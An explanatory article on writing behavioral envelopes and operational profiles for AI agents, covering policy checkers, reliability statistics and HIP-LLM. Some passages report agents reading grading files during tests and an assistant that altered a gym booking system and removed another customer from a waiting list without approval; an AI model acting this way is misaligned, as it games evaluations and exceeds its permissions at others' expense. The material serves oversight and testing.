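# Specifying an AI Agent's Expected Behavior Before Deployment

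## What it means to state an agent's normal behavior in advance

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. Each of these actions, such as reading a file or sending a payment, is a tool call. An agent's deployer is the organization that configures it, gives it access to tools and puts it to work. Before the agent starts work, the deployer can write a behavioral envelope, which states which requests and actions count as normal for that agent, within what limits, and how often each should occur.

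The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on the definition of an agent. It instead identifies common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets.

In aviation, a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Byron Cook, an Amazon scientist who works on mathematical proofs about software, applied the word "envelope" to agents in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (Vogels, 2026), an interview with Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. Cook said that someone using AI to help write poetry doesn't need to trust it, but that trust is crucial in banking, where "we need to specify the envelopes in which the agents can operate". Software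 should then keep the agents within those envelopes. Cook did not explain his choice of word. By August 2026, *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) had formally defined the full phrase "behavioral envelope".

### A refund agent for an online shop

For example, a shop might use an agent to handle customers' messages about their orders. The agent receives 200,000 requests a month and makes about five tool calls for each, or about one million calls in total. It is allowed to look up orders, refund up to $200 without approval, and email the customer. Before launch, the shop's staff expect 60% of requests (120,000 a month) to be about order status, 30% (60,000) to be for refunds, and 10% (20,000) to be for address changes.

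When the shop compares the requests with the permitted actions, it finds that the agent has no tool for changing an address, which one customer in ten will want to do. The shop could add the tool, but thieves also change addresses to divert parcels. It therefore decides that the agent will email these customers a link to their account page, where they can make the change themselves.

IMDA describes similar sorting at Dayos, a company that sells business automation. Dayos replaced its own help-desk software with an agent that reads every internal IT request. Before launch, its staff scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and other low-risk requests, which make up 60% of the total. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent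 proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not act on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

### Rules, expectations and conditions

"Refund no more than $200 without approval" is a rule. It concerns what the agent may do, and one unapproved refund of $201 breaks it. Luo and Leon-Garcia build their whole definition from rules. They call the record of an application's actions, states and human approvals over time a trace, written τ, and define the envelope as the set of permitted traces:

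E = {τ ∈ T : Permitted(τ) = 1}

T is the set of all conceivable traces. The rules on what is permitted cover the tools and data each agent may access, how much discretion it has, where a human must approve, and how much money and time it may spend.

A deployer can state an expectation about the requests an agent will receive, such as "About 30% of requests will be for refunds." Testing this expectation requires a count over many requests, because no single request can contradict it. Reliability engineers call a list of the kinds of demand on a system, with the probability of each, an operational profile. A deployer can also state expectations about the agent's own conduct. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent with a refusal rate of 3%, an average trade of $5,000 and a response time of 220 milliseconds. If the agent's documentation specifies responses in under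 200 milliseconds, the mismatch raises a flag. The flag does not identify the cause, which could be a change in the model, an overloaded server or tampering.

Rules and expectations both hold only under certain conditions. The shop's 30% figure is for an ordinary month under the current returns policy; in the weeks after Christmas, the share could double without anything being wrong. The $200 limit depends on the order database being online, so that the agent can confirm the purchase before it pays. Engineers call the full set of such conditions an operational design domain.

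Keeping rules and expectations separate matters because an action can follow the rules and still be unexpected. Sixty thousand refund requests a month is about 83 an hour. If the agent issues 400 refunds of $199 in one hour, each refund obeys the rule, but the shop pays out $79,600. The high count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since hundreds of people may be returning a faulty product. Software that examines each refund separately would not detect the unusual count. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) makes the general point that whether behavior is admissible depends on the whole run, including the mix of actions in it, while the enforcement tools in practical use judge actions one at a time. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and lowers the priority of the public-safety share step by step. Each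 step passes its check, but the network still misses a mandatory recovery deadline.

An agent can also behave unexpectedly and still produce a correct result, so a deployer who checks only results would miss the behavior. *AgentSpy* (2026) ran agents in an isolated environment and recorded the commands, files and network traffic involved. Of the runs that passed every test, 18% showed activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the grading files.

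The reverse case, an action that is expected but harmful, is harder to deal with. For example, the agent might refund $60 to someone who has taken over a customer's account. The amount is under the limit, refunds are common, and the count for the day looks ordinary, so the refund is inside the envelope even though it is wrong. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, also use refunds to make this argument. A standard authorization system, they write, can confirm that a refund is within the agent's limit, but not determine whether it needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or falls in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The shop could turn some of these conditions into further rules, but the agent may have no information that reveals the stolen account.

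### Checkers, alarms and misaligned behavior

A checker is software that compares each proposed or completed action with the envelope and allows, blocks or reports it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) that the checker intercepts every tool call in real time. The policy is the part of an envelope that a checker can check, written as rules.

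AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which explains the rule language, uses a refund tool as its example. The plain-English requirements are that only a user named John may process refunds, and that refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The corresponding rule permits only amounts under $500, so it would block John from refunding exactly $500 even though the requirements allow it. That would be a false alarm, meaning an alert or block triggered by acceptable behavior. A miss is unacceptable behavior that triggers no alert or block, like the $60 refund to the account thief.

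A checker can allow for responses between yes and no. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes "delegation envelopes" with a border zone. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates to a person or abstains outside it. Often the system can only estimate whether an action meets the requirements, because it has to interpret ordinary language or uncertain evidence. In those cases, the proposal allows the action if the estimated probability reaches a threshold, which never falls as actions become more severe. The refund agent could look up an order on a fair guess about which one the customer means, but would need more certainty before issuing a refund.

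An agent's behavior is misaligned when its own actions depart from what its deployer or user intends. This differs from a malfunction, such as a payment server failing and sending a refund twice, and from an attack, such as a customer hiding instructions in an email that the agent then obeys. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency discussed an example of misaligned behavior in August (ASD, 2026). A user had asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the gym permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. A rule confining the assistant to its own user's bookings would have prohibited the removal.

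This definition leaves out what the agent "wanted". According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Much research therefore uses a narrower notion of alignment, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." An envelope also describes behavior, but it includes only the intentions that someone remembered to write down.

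### Who writes it

The deployer, who knows the refund policy and bears the consequences, does most of the work of specifying the agent's behavior. IMDA holds that organizations remain accountable for the actions of the agents they deploy. The model developer, the company that trained the underlying language model, also sets limits, but these apply to all its customers and cannot include a particular shop's $200 limit. Users can add narrower limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above an amount they choose. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

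These limits can conflict. In the design by Kaul and colleagues, a proposed action must satisfy three separate authorities: the access the owner delegated, the behavioral rules the owner signed, and a contract describing what the action does on the site where it takes effect. The most restrictive result applies, so if the delegated access does not cover an action, approval under the other rules cannot permit it. In the shop example, a manager could approve a refund that the shop's rules hold for review, but that approval would not expand the agent's payment access.

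### Why write it before launch

Testers can use an envelope to make a trial resemble a real month. Out of 1,000 trial requests, the shop could make 600 about order status, 300 about refunds and 100 about addresses. They can check the rules by trying to talk the agent into a $201 refund. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work.

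Defining normal behavior before deployment also keeps the agent's record from influencing the definition. Suppose that in the first month the agent pays refunds without looking up the orders. A manager who defines normal behavior afterward, with the log open, may well take the habit for normal. A learned baseline, a model of normal behavior that software derives from recorded runs, has the same weakness if the habit was there from the first day. Expected frequencies are also better recorded in advance. If the staff forecast 30% for refund requests and the actual figure for the month is 45%, somebody has to explain the difference, even if the forecast was just poor.

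Writing the specification first helps separate two questions that are easily confused. Singapore AISI uses "specification" for defining the behavior people want, "validation" for checking whether that definition meets the needs of users, developers or society, and "verification" for checking whether the system conforms to it. An agent can pass verification by following the shop's envelope perfectly, even if the envelope would fail validation.

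Alarms also need a standard. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* calls a written role "the simplest control an agent can have, and the one most often skipped". Without one, AWS argues, teams set monitoring thresholds for workloads they have only assumed. This is a vendor's engineering advice, and AWS cites no comparison of agents with and without a written role. The reasoning still holds, because an alarm for "too many refunds" needs a number, and if nobody states it openly, whoever configures the alarm will pick it. AWS also recommends a named owner for the document and a quarterly review, so a deployer can revise the expected behavior as long as the change is deliberate and recorded.

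### The difficulty with general-purpose agents

The shop's agent is easy to specify because it does one job with a handful of tools. A general-purpose agent might prepare a tax return in the morning and clear out old files in the afternoon. Deleting a folder is expected during the second task but would be a serious mistake during the first. Some agents operate a computer and its browser directly, and IMDA notes that they can take any action a person could take there. A list of permitted actions for such an agent is either so long that it excludes almost nothing or so short that it blocks ordinary work.

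Luo and Leon-Garcia regard this openness as the reason to use agents at all, since agents can handle situations that nobody enumerated at design time. They propose fixing outer limits and leaving the agent free within them. But a trace inside those limits can still fail the task, as they acknowledge, and judging success takes criteria specific to the application. IMDA suggests that agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context, risk level and task, so some permissions would be specified when a request arrives rather than before launch.

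Research offers more help with enforcing rules than with deciding what they should be. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found only 26 that dealt with requirements, the fewest for any stage of development. They found that these 26 papers offer detailed methods mainly for enforcing requirements that somebody has already supplied, rather than for deriving them.

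The difficulty affects some parts of an envelope more than others. For almost any agent, a deployer can write in advance the rules that hold whatever the request, such as a spending cap or a ban on touching other people's accounts. A deployer can also form expectations in advance. The shop can forecast the mix of 200,000 requests, even though it cannot know what its next customer will ask. But no one can write the correct sequence of actions for a request that no one has seen.

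## How reliability engineers build an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, devised the operational profile so that software tests would resemble real use. How often a telephone system fails depends partly on what its subscribers do with it, so a test that exercises every feature equally will mislead if subscribers use some features a thousand times as often as others. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, says that realistic testing was the original aim but that the profile soon proved useful for other purposes, such as dividing up work. A team that knows which features customers use most can concentrate its development and testing there. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, notes that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used features have already had the most testing.

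### From customers to operations

*The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (Musa, 1992) presented the method with examples from the first project to use it, AT&T's international office telephone exchange. The 1993 paper divides the work into progressively narrower steps. Engineers begin with customer types, which are groups of organizations that buy the product for similar purposes. Within each customer type, they identify user types, which are groups of people who use the product in much the same way. They then separate system modes, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance, because the mix of tasks differs between them. For each mode, they list functions, which are the tasks as a user would describe them. Finally, they translate the functions into operations, which are the tasks as the finished software carries them out.

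Each step has its own probabilities, which the engineers multiply. Suppose a manufacturer sells telephone exchanges to hotels, which account for 60% of use, and hospitals, which account for 40%. Staff account for 20% of use in hotels and 90% in hospitals, and guests and patients account for the rest. The staff's share of all use is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. If 95% of staff use happens in normal mode, and one in ten of those requests is to forward a call, then call forwarding by staff in normal mode makes up 0.48 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 4.6%, of all use. Few people could guess that figure directly, but the sales department knows how many hotels bought the product, and a receptionist can estimate how often she forwards a call.

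Functions and operations do not always match one to one. Forwarding a call is one function to a receptionist, but if the software uses different code for inside extensions and outside numbers, engineers list two operations, because a test of one could miss a fault in the other.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014), a set of course slides, describes a shorter method. Engineers first identify everyone and everything that can start an operation, including maintenance staff, other systems and the product itself, which may run scheduled jobs. They list the operations for each initiator and ask at least one expert per initiator to check the list for gaps. They then find how often each operation occurs and convert the rates to probabilities. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations and takes about half an hour of staff time per operation,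 so a list of 200 would take about 100 hours.

### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers convert each operation's rate to a probability by dividing it by the total rate for all operations, which is easier than finding the rates themselves. If a system carries out 100,000 operations an hour and 17,000 of them are fax calls, the probability of a fax call is 0.17.

For a new release of an existing product, engineers can count operations in the previous release's logs. For a new product, they can look at a similar system or the company's business plans. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, Musa writes that engineers often do not know how much usage data the business side has. Companies usually require a business case before approving a new product, and to show a profit, it typically has to estimate how much customers will use each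 function.

If no data exist, engineers estimate the probability of each operation. Musa and Williams suggest grouping the rare operations and giving each the same probability, or using the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They also recommend building a counter into the software so that the next release can start from real figures.

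Estimates are common even among organizations that take the method seriously. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, ranks organizations on five levels. Those at the first level divide testing equally among all but the critical functions, those at the next three estimate their profiles, and only those at the top level build profiles from field data and measure how customers use the product. Musa argues on StickyMinds that a profile with errors is still far better than none. He gives no measurements for this claim, and a test profile that differs from actual use can bias the reliability estimate.

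### Fone Follower

Musa's teaching example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service based on a real AT&T project, with some details changed to protect proprietary data. A subscriber phones the service and enters the numbers where calls should go at different times. Fone Follower then forwards incoming voice calls and faxes to those numbers. If nobody answers a voice call, it tries the subscriber's pager, if any, and then voice mail.

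The initiators are subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network that delivers the calls, and Fone Follower itself. Musa and Williams give these operations and probabilities, along with a first allocation of 500 test cases:

| Operation | Probability | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.17 | 85 |
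| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.13 | 65 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 | 50 |
| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Audit a section of the phone number database | 0.009 | 5 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0 |

Each allocation is the probability multiplied by 500 and rounded, so fax calls get 17% of the cases, or 85. The total depends on resources. In the course's example, the estimate from the amount of code is 640 new test cases, the staff have time to prepare 600, and the budget would pay for 800, so the team settles on 600. The table covers only the base product, not the version for Japan.

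Allocating test cases in proportion to use leaves the rarest operations with none. Recovery from a hardware failure is very rare, but if it doesn't work, the whole service may stay down. Musa and Williams therefore give every operation at least one test case and add more for critical operations, according to how rarely they are allowed to fail.

To calculate the extra cases, engineers need a target for the number of failures. In the example, the whole service may fail 200 times per million calls. The telephone network accounts for 95 of those failures, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for Fone Follower's own software. The limit for failed hardware recoveries is much stricter, at 0.025 per million calls. Since 100 is 4,000 times 0.025, the engineers multiply the share of tests for this operation by 4,000:

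500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2

Hardware recovery now gets two test cases, and adding and deleting a subscriber get one each, which brings the total to 504. The team can run the four extra cases or trim the others in proportion.

The 85 fax cases also have to differ from one another. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the software should process differently. For example, numbers in the local calling area are one class of destination. Testers choose each class with equal probability, even if most real faxes go to local numbers. The profile therefore determines how many fax tests there are, but not how closely they resemble typical faxes.

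Testers first run each new test case on its own. They then run many at once, at random times, choosing operations according to the profile. The second round can reveal faults that appear only when operations interact, for example when a fax arrives while a subscriber is changing the forwarding number.

Musa and Williams use a small calculation to justify testing operations in proportion to their use. Operation A makes up 90% of use and operation B 10%. Each has ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team divides its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted total falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

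The proportional split is better than the equal one, but on these assumptions, testing A for all ten hours would be better still. That would leave a weighted total of only 1.0, with B untested. Weighting by frequency alone can thus lead testers to ignore a rare operation completely, which is why the minimum of one test and the extra cases for critical operations matter.

### The probability of failure on demand

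A demand is one complete request to a system, from input to finished result. The profile allows engineers to calculate the probability that the system will fail on the next one:

P(failure on demand) = Σₓ p(x) · F(x)

Here x is a particular demand, p(x) is its probability, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not. Σₓ adds up the products over all possible demands. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version of this formula for safety equipment that counts only dangerous failures. It assumes that the system always responds to the same demand in the same way, and that every response is judged correctly.

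Suppose Fone Follower fails on one in every 1,000 fax calls, fails whenever it has to recover from a hardware failure, and otherwise works perfectly. The sum is then:

0.17 × 0.001 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000171

That is 171 failures per million operations, of which 170 are failed faxes and only one comes from the complete inability to recover from a hardware failure. The formula counts all failures equally, so a deployer that cares about damage has to set separate targets for different kinds of failure.

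The result also depends on the user. With the same software and the same faults, an office where 80% of operations are fax calls would see about 800 failed faxes per million operations, while an office that never receives faxes would see none. Zhao concludes that a reliability figure means little until someone specifies whose use it describes and what that user counts as a failure.

Testers can't try every demand, but they can draw demands at random from the profile and use the share that fail to estimate the probability of failure. This works if the draws are independent and the system doesn't change during testing. Even if 500 random demands produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. To show with the same confidence that Fone Follower meets its target of 100 per million, they would need about 30,000 demands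 without a failure.

Testers can sometimes reach a decision without fixing the number of tests in advance. In Musa's example, a component with a target of four failures per million calls fails after 187,500 calls in total, again after 312,500, and a third time after 1.25 million. At the target rate, testers would expect 0.75, 1.25 and 5 failures by those points. The first two results are too close to the target for a decision. By the third, the component has failed three times instead of the expected five, so the testers accept it, with a risk of error that they chose beforehand.

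### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Testers who want to find faults should try whatever is likely to expose them, such as unusual inputs, awkward combinations and anything that has broken before. To estimate how often a system will fail in future use, testers should instead try what users will try, in the same proportions, although this may find fewer new faults.

A count of faults can't replace that rate, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao illustrates this with Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults Adams examined were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could learn of such faults only because many machines ran the same software. A hundred of these faults together add 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five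 years adds 0.2. Fixing that one fault improves reliability ten times as much as fixing the other hundred.

The online shop with the refund agent has planned both kinds of test. It will run 1,000 trial requests in the expected proportions to estimate reliability, and try to talk the agent into a $201 refund to find faults. If three out of 100 such attempts succeed, the shop has found a serious weakness, but it cannot conclude that 3% of refunds will go wrong, since most customers will never try this. A clean result on the 1,000 ordinary requests would not show that the agent can resist pressure, because the sample might not include anyone who applies it.

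Testers can combine the two purposes if they correct for the difference in frequencies. Suppose they suspect fax calls and devote half of a random test to them, although faxes make up only 17% of use. Each fax failure should then count as 0.17/0.5 = 0.34 of a failure in the estimate. The correction requires a known profile, and it does not help against a deliberate attacker, who will repeatedly send a request once they find that it makes the system fail, however rare it was before. Zhao therefore treats reliability claims as an addition to security analysis, not a replacement.

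### The results Musa reported at AT&T

On StickyMinds, Musa reports what happened when AT&T applied his wider method, software reliability engineering, to two releases of its International Definity PBX, an office telephone exchange. Customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten, system testing time halved, and total development time fell by 30%. Thousands of the exchanges then ran for two years without a serious outage.

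These figures come from a practitioner's account of a success, not a controlled comparison. Musa does not explain what else changed between releases, such as the staff, the difficulty of the new features or other efforts to improve quality. Besides the operational profile, the method includes failure targets, a choice of review practices and statistical tracking during tests. Musa also consulted on the method and taught a paid course on it, which the article advertises. The figures may still be accurate, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from writing down expected use.

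Other evidence from the period is also limited. Musa cites a 1997 survey in which half of Microsoft's software development groups had used the method and reported benefits such as better test coverage. The survey is evidence that engineers found the method practical, which is a weaker claim than a tenfold fall in customer problems. In *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), Bell Labs staff describe the profile as a cost-effective way to direct the testing of a large system. However, reliability in a trial before general release differed from what they expected, and they attributed this to differences in the operational profile.

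An operational profile appears to take little time or money. Musa puts the initial effort at no more than three working days per person, and the continuing cost at 0.1% to 3% of the project's budget. A shop with three main types of request might write its first profile in an afternoon. A profile can therefore be worth writing even if its results are smaller than AT&T's.

### A profile of requests is not a profile of actions

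An operational profile describes what users ask of a system. It provides p(x), the probability of each demand, in the failure formula. The system's response enters the formula only through F(x), which records whether the response was a failure. For example, the profile for Fone Follower shows that 17% of operations are fax calls, but it does not describe the steps the software takes when a fax arrives.

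Engineers of conventional software could usually leave those steps out because programmers had already written them. Fone Follower looks up the forwarding number and sends the fax there. It may do this badly, but it cannot decide to call the sender and ask whether the fax is urgent. Even the database audit, which Fone Follower starts on its own, is on the list because its designers put it in the product.

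An agent chooses its steps as it works. When a customer asks the shop for a refund, the agent might look up the order, make the payment and send an email. It might also pay without looking anything up, or search through the customer's older orders for no clear reason. In every case, the operational profile would show only one more refund request. A behavioral envelope therefore also needs a profile of actions, which lists the tool calls the deployer expects for each type of request and how often they should occur.

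The two profiles are most informative together. The shop has forecast 60,000 refund requests a month. Suppose it expects the agent to grant 80% of them, or 48,000, but the agent pays 60,000 refunds. If requests rose to 75,000, the agent is still granting 80%, and the shop should find out why more customers are returning goods. If there were 60,000 requests, the agent granted every one, and the shop should examine its decisions. A profile of actions alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the number of refunds is the same in both.

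Frequencies also leave out the order of the steps. An agent that pays each refund before looking up the order makes the same number of each type of tool call as one that looks up the order first. To tell them apart, the shop has to state that the lookup must come before the payment.

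## Estimating an operational profile for a language-model agent

The failure formula for conventional software assumes that someone can list every demand and that the system always responds to a given demand in the same way. Neither assumption holds for a language-model agent. Customers can word a refund request in more ways than anyone could list, and the agent may handle the same message correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

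Researchers carry the method over by sorting demands into groups of similar difficulty and measuring a failure rate for each group:

P(failure) = Σₖ pₖ · θₖ

Here k is a group of demands, pₖ is that group's share of all demands, and θₖ is the probability that the agent fails on a demand from the group. The shares pₖ make up the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example using success rates instead of failure rates, in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the shares are reversed, it is 0.65.

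Each group should contain demands of similar difficulty because θₖ is an average over the group. Suppose the online shop puts all refund requests in one group, but its agent fails on 1% of refunds for whole orders and 20% of refunds for part of an order. A trial with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 10.5%. If nine out of ten real requests are for whole orders, the true rate is 2.9%. Splitting the group would fix the error, but each new group would have fewer trial requests.

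Wording can also matter within a group. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. He therefore proposes a second distribution within each group, for how often users phrase the same demand in each way. The shop could sample these phrasings from old customer emails. If its staff write all the trial requests themselves, the trial may never include a message with no punctuation and the wrong order number.

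### HIP-LLM and its ranges of prior beliefs

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a full statistical method called HIP-LLM. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, with the tasks drawn at random from a stated operational profile. By this definition, a model that succeeds on 98% of single tasks has a reliability of only 82% over ten tasks.

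HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy. The paper's experiments use two domains, coding and reasoning, each divided into two narrower groups. The method treats the domains as independent but the groups within a domain as related, so failures in one coding group also lower the estimated reliability for the other. This helps when a group has few test results, but it could mislead if the groups have less in common than the assessor thinks.

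The calculation is Bayesian, so the assessor starts with a belief about the success rate, called a prior, and updates it with test results. When results are scarce, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and two sensible assessors may choose different priors. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation over a range of priors and reports the range of answers.

The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. One prior is equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails, and it gives an estimate of (3 + 2)/(10 + 4) = 0.36. If the imaginary heads and tails can each range from one to three, the estimate ranges from 4/14 = 0.29, with one head and three tails, to 6/14 = 0.43, with three heads and one tail. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is narrower than its own ranges imply.) With 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the same priors would all give 0.30, because the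 data would far outweigh them.

An assessor can therefore start from a vague opinion. In the paper's example, an assessor thinks a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and is about as confident as if they had watched it attempt 30 to 100 of them. HIP-LLM converts both ranges into sets of priors.

The range of answers does not cover all of the uncertainty. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. In the smaller of two trials, with 100 to 1,000 results per group, its central estimates ran from 57.4% to 58.2% even with the correct operational profile. The true rate was outside that range but inside the wider 90% interval, which also allows for sampling error. The larger trial is harder to interpret because two of its three sets of central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals, which suggests an error in the table.

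### One model, two reading tests

The paper's clearest result concerns GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two reading-comprehension tests. The model answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high school exams. A user whose work is 80% like BoolQ and 20% like RACE-H would see this success rate:

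0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552 = 0.84

With the shares reversed, the rate is 0.2 × 0.909 + 0.8 × 0.552 = 0.62. The first user has about a 17% chance of getting ten correct answers in a row, and the second has less than 1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that the researchers also tested, scored 90% and 84%, so its success rate would be 89% for the first user and 85% for the second. An operational profile matters most when a model is much better at some tasks than others, and testers can check this before they know anything about usage. If the refund agent failed equally often on every type of request, the shop would not need an accurate 60/30/10 forecast for this purpose.

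None of these mixes came from real users. For their main results, the researchers set each group's share according to the number of questions in its test set, which they say is unsuitable for a real deployment. HIP-LLM takes an operational profile as an input, so the deployer still has to obtain one.

### When the shares are uncertain

The obvious source is a log of past demands. A simple formula gives a range for each group's share:

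m/(s + M) ≤ expected share ≤ (m + s)/(s + M)

M is the number of demands in the log, m is the number that belong to the group, and s is the weight of the prior belief, measured in imaginary demands. The lower end counts none of the imaginary demands as belonging to the group, and the upper end counts all of them. The formula comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1996. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested an s between 1 and 2.

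Suppose s = 2 and the shop has logged ten requests, three of them for refunds. The share of refund requests is then between 3/12 and 5/12, or 0.25 to 0.42. With 100 logged requests, 30 of them for refunds, the range shrinks to between 30/102 and 32/102, or 0.29 to 0.31.

Because the share of each question type is a range, the estimated success rate is too. If RACE-H questions make up between 25% and 42% of someone's work and BoolQ questions make up the rest, GPT-4o's success rate is between 76% and 82%. With the narrower range from 100 logged demands, it is about 80%.

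A range of 0.29 to 0.31 understates the uncertainty because the formula accounts for the choice of prior but not for chance variation in which 100 requests arrived. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 100 runs from about 0.21 to 0.40. The log must also resemble future use. A thousand requests from a quiet month in spring would give a very narrow range but be a poor guide to the weeks after Christmas.

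The formula also handles rare requests poorly. Suppose the log of 100 requests contains no reports of a stolen account, but the shop's staff believe from experience that these make up between 0.5% and 5% of all requests. The formula can include this belief by counting between 0.5% and 5% of each imaginary demand as a stolen-account report. With s = 2, the upper end of the estimate becomes (0 + 2 × 0.05)/102, or about 0.1%, and the lower end about 0.01%. The staff's belief therefore has little effect on the result, even though a request type that makes up 1% of the total would be absent from more than a third of logs this size.

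Reliability engineers have had the same problem when estimating how often one cause makes several components fail together. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model "learns too fast" from categories with zero counts. A larger s slows the learning. At s = 100, the range for stolen accounts would be 0.25% to 2.5%. The shop would then have to justify treating its staff's experience as equivalent to 100 logged requests, but that assumption would be explicit.

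### Three models read chemical hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extended HIP-LLM to a system of several agents. The system takes a chemical's name in code form and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the chemical's page, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images. The researchers tested only the third agent, using saved pages, to see whether three copies built on different models would be more reliable than one.

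The study tested three models on nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, submitting each substance ten times to each model, for 270 calls. Server errors invalidated three calls. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the hazard statements in the official record. Two substances had a single hazard statement and seven had more than one. The researchers set the operational profile at 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. They did not use the interval formula because they chose these shares instead of counting them in a log.

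In the voting arrangement, the system keeps each hazard statement that a majority of the three models report. The researchers estimated the arrangement's failure rate from the models' separate results. They counted the vote as a failure if at least two models failed, and assumed the voting software would fail once in 1,000 demands.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate |
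|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected well against the worst model but was not clearly better than the best model alone. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, so the other two models could only outvote it when it was right. A deployer who can identify the best model in advance may therefore gain nothing from adding two weaker ones. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the best model is the relevant comparison, because a deployer who decides against voting still has to pick a model.

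The voting software can also become the main weakness. If it fails on 5% of demands, the estimated failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and most of the advantage over the middle model disappears. The one observed failure had a related cause, a server error that removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The calculation did not include this case.

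They then examined how much the operational profile mattered. With the share of single-statement substances fixed at 20%, the interval for the voting system was 2.64 percentage points wide. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the width grew to 3.82 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models' failure rates therefore accounted for more of the final width than uncertainty about usage did. In this example, more testing would have narrowed the interval more than a better usage log. The result depends on the range they chose for the share, and the part of the width that comes from the models' failure rates is underestimated.

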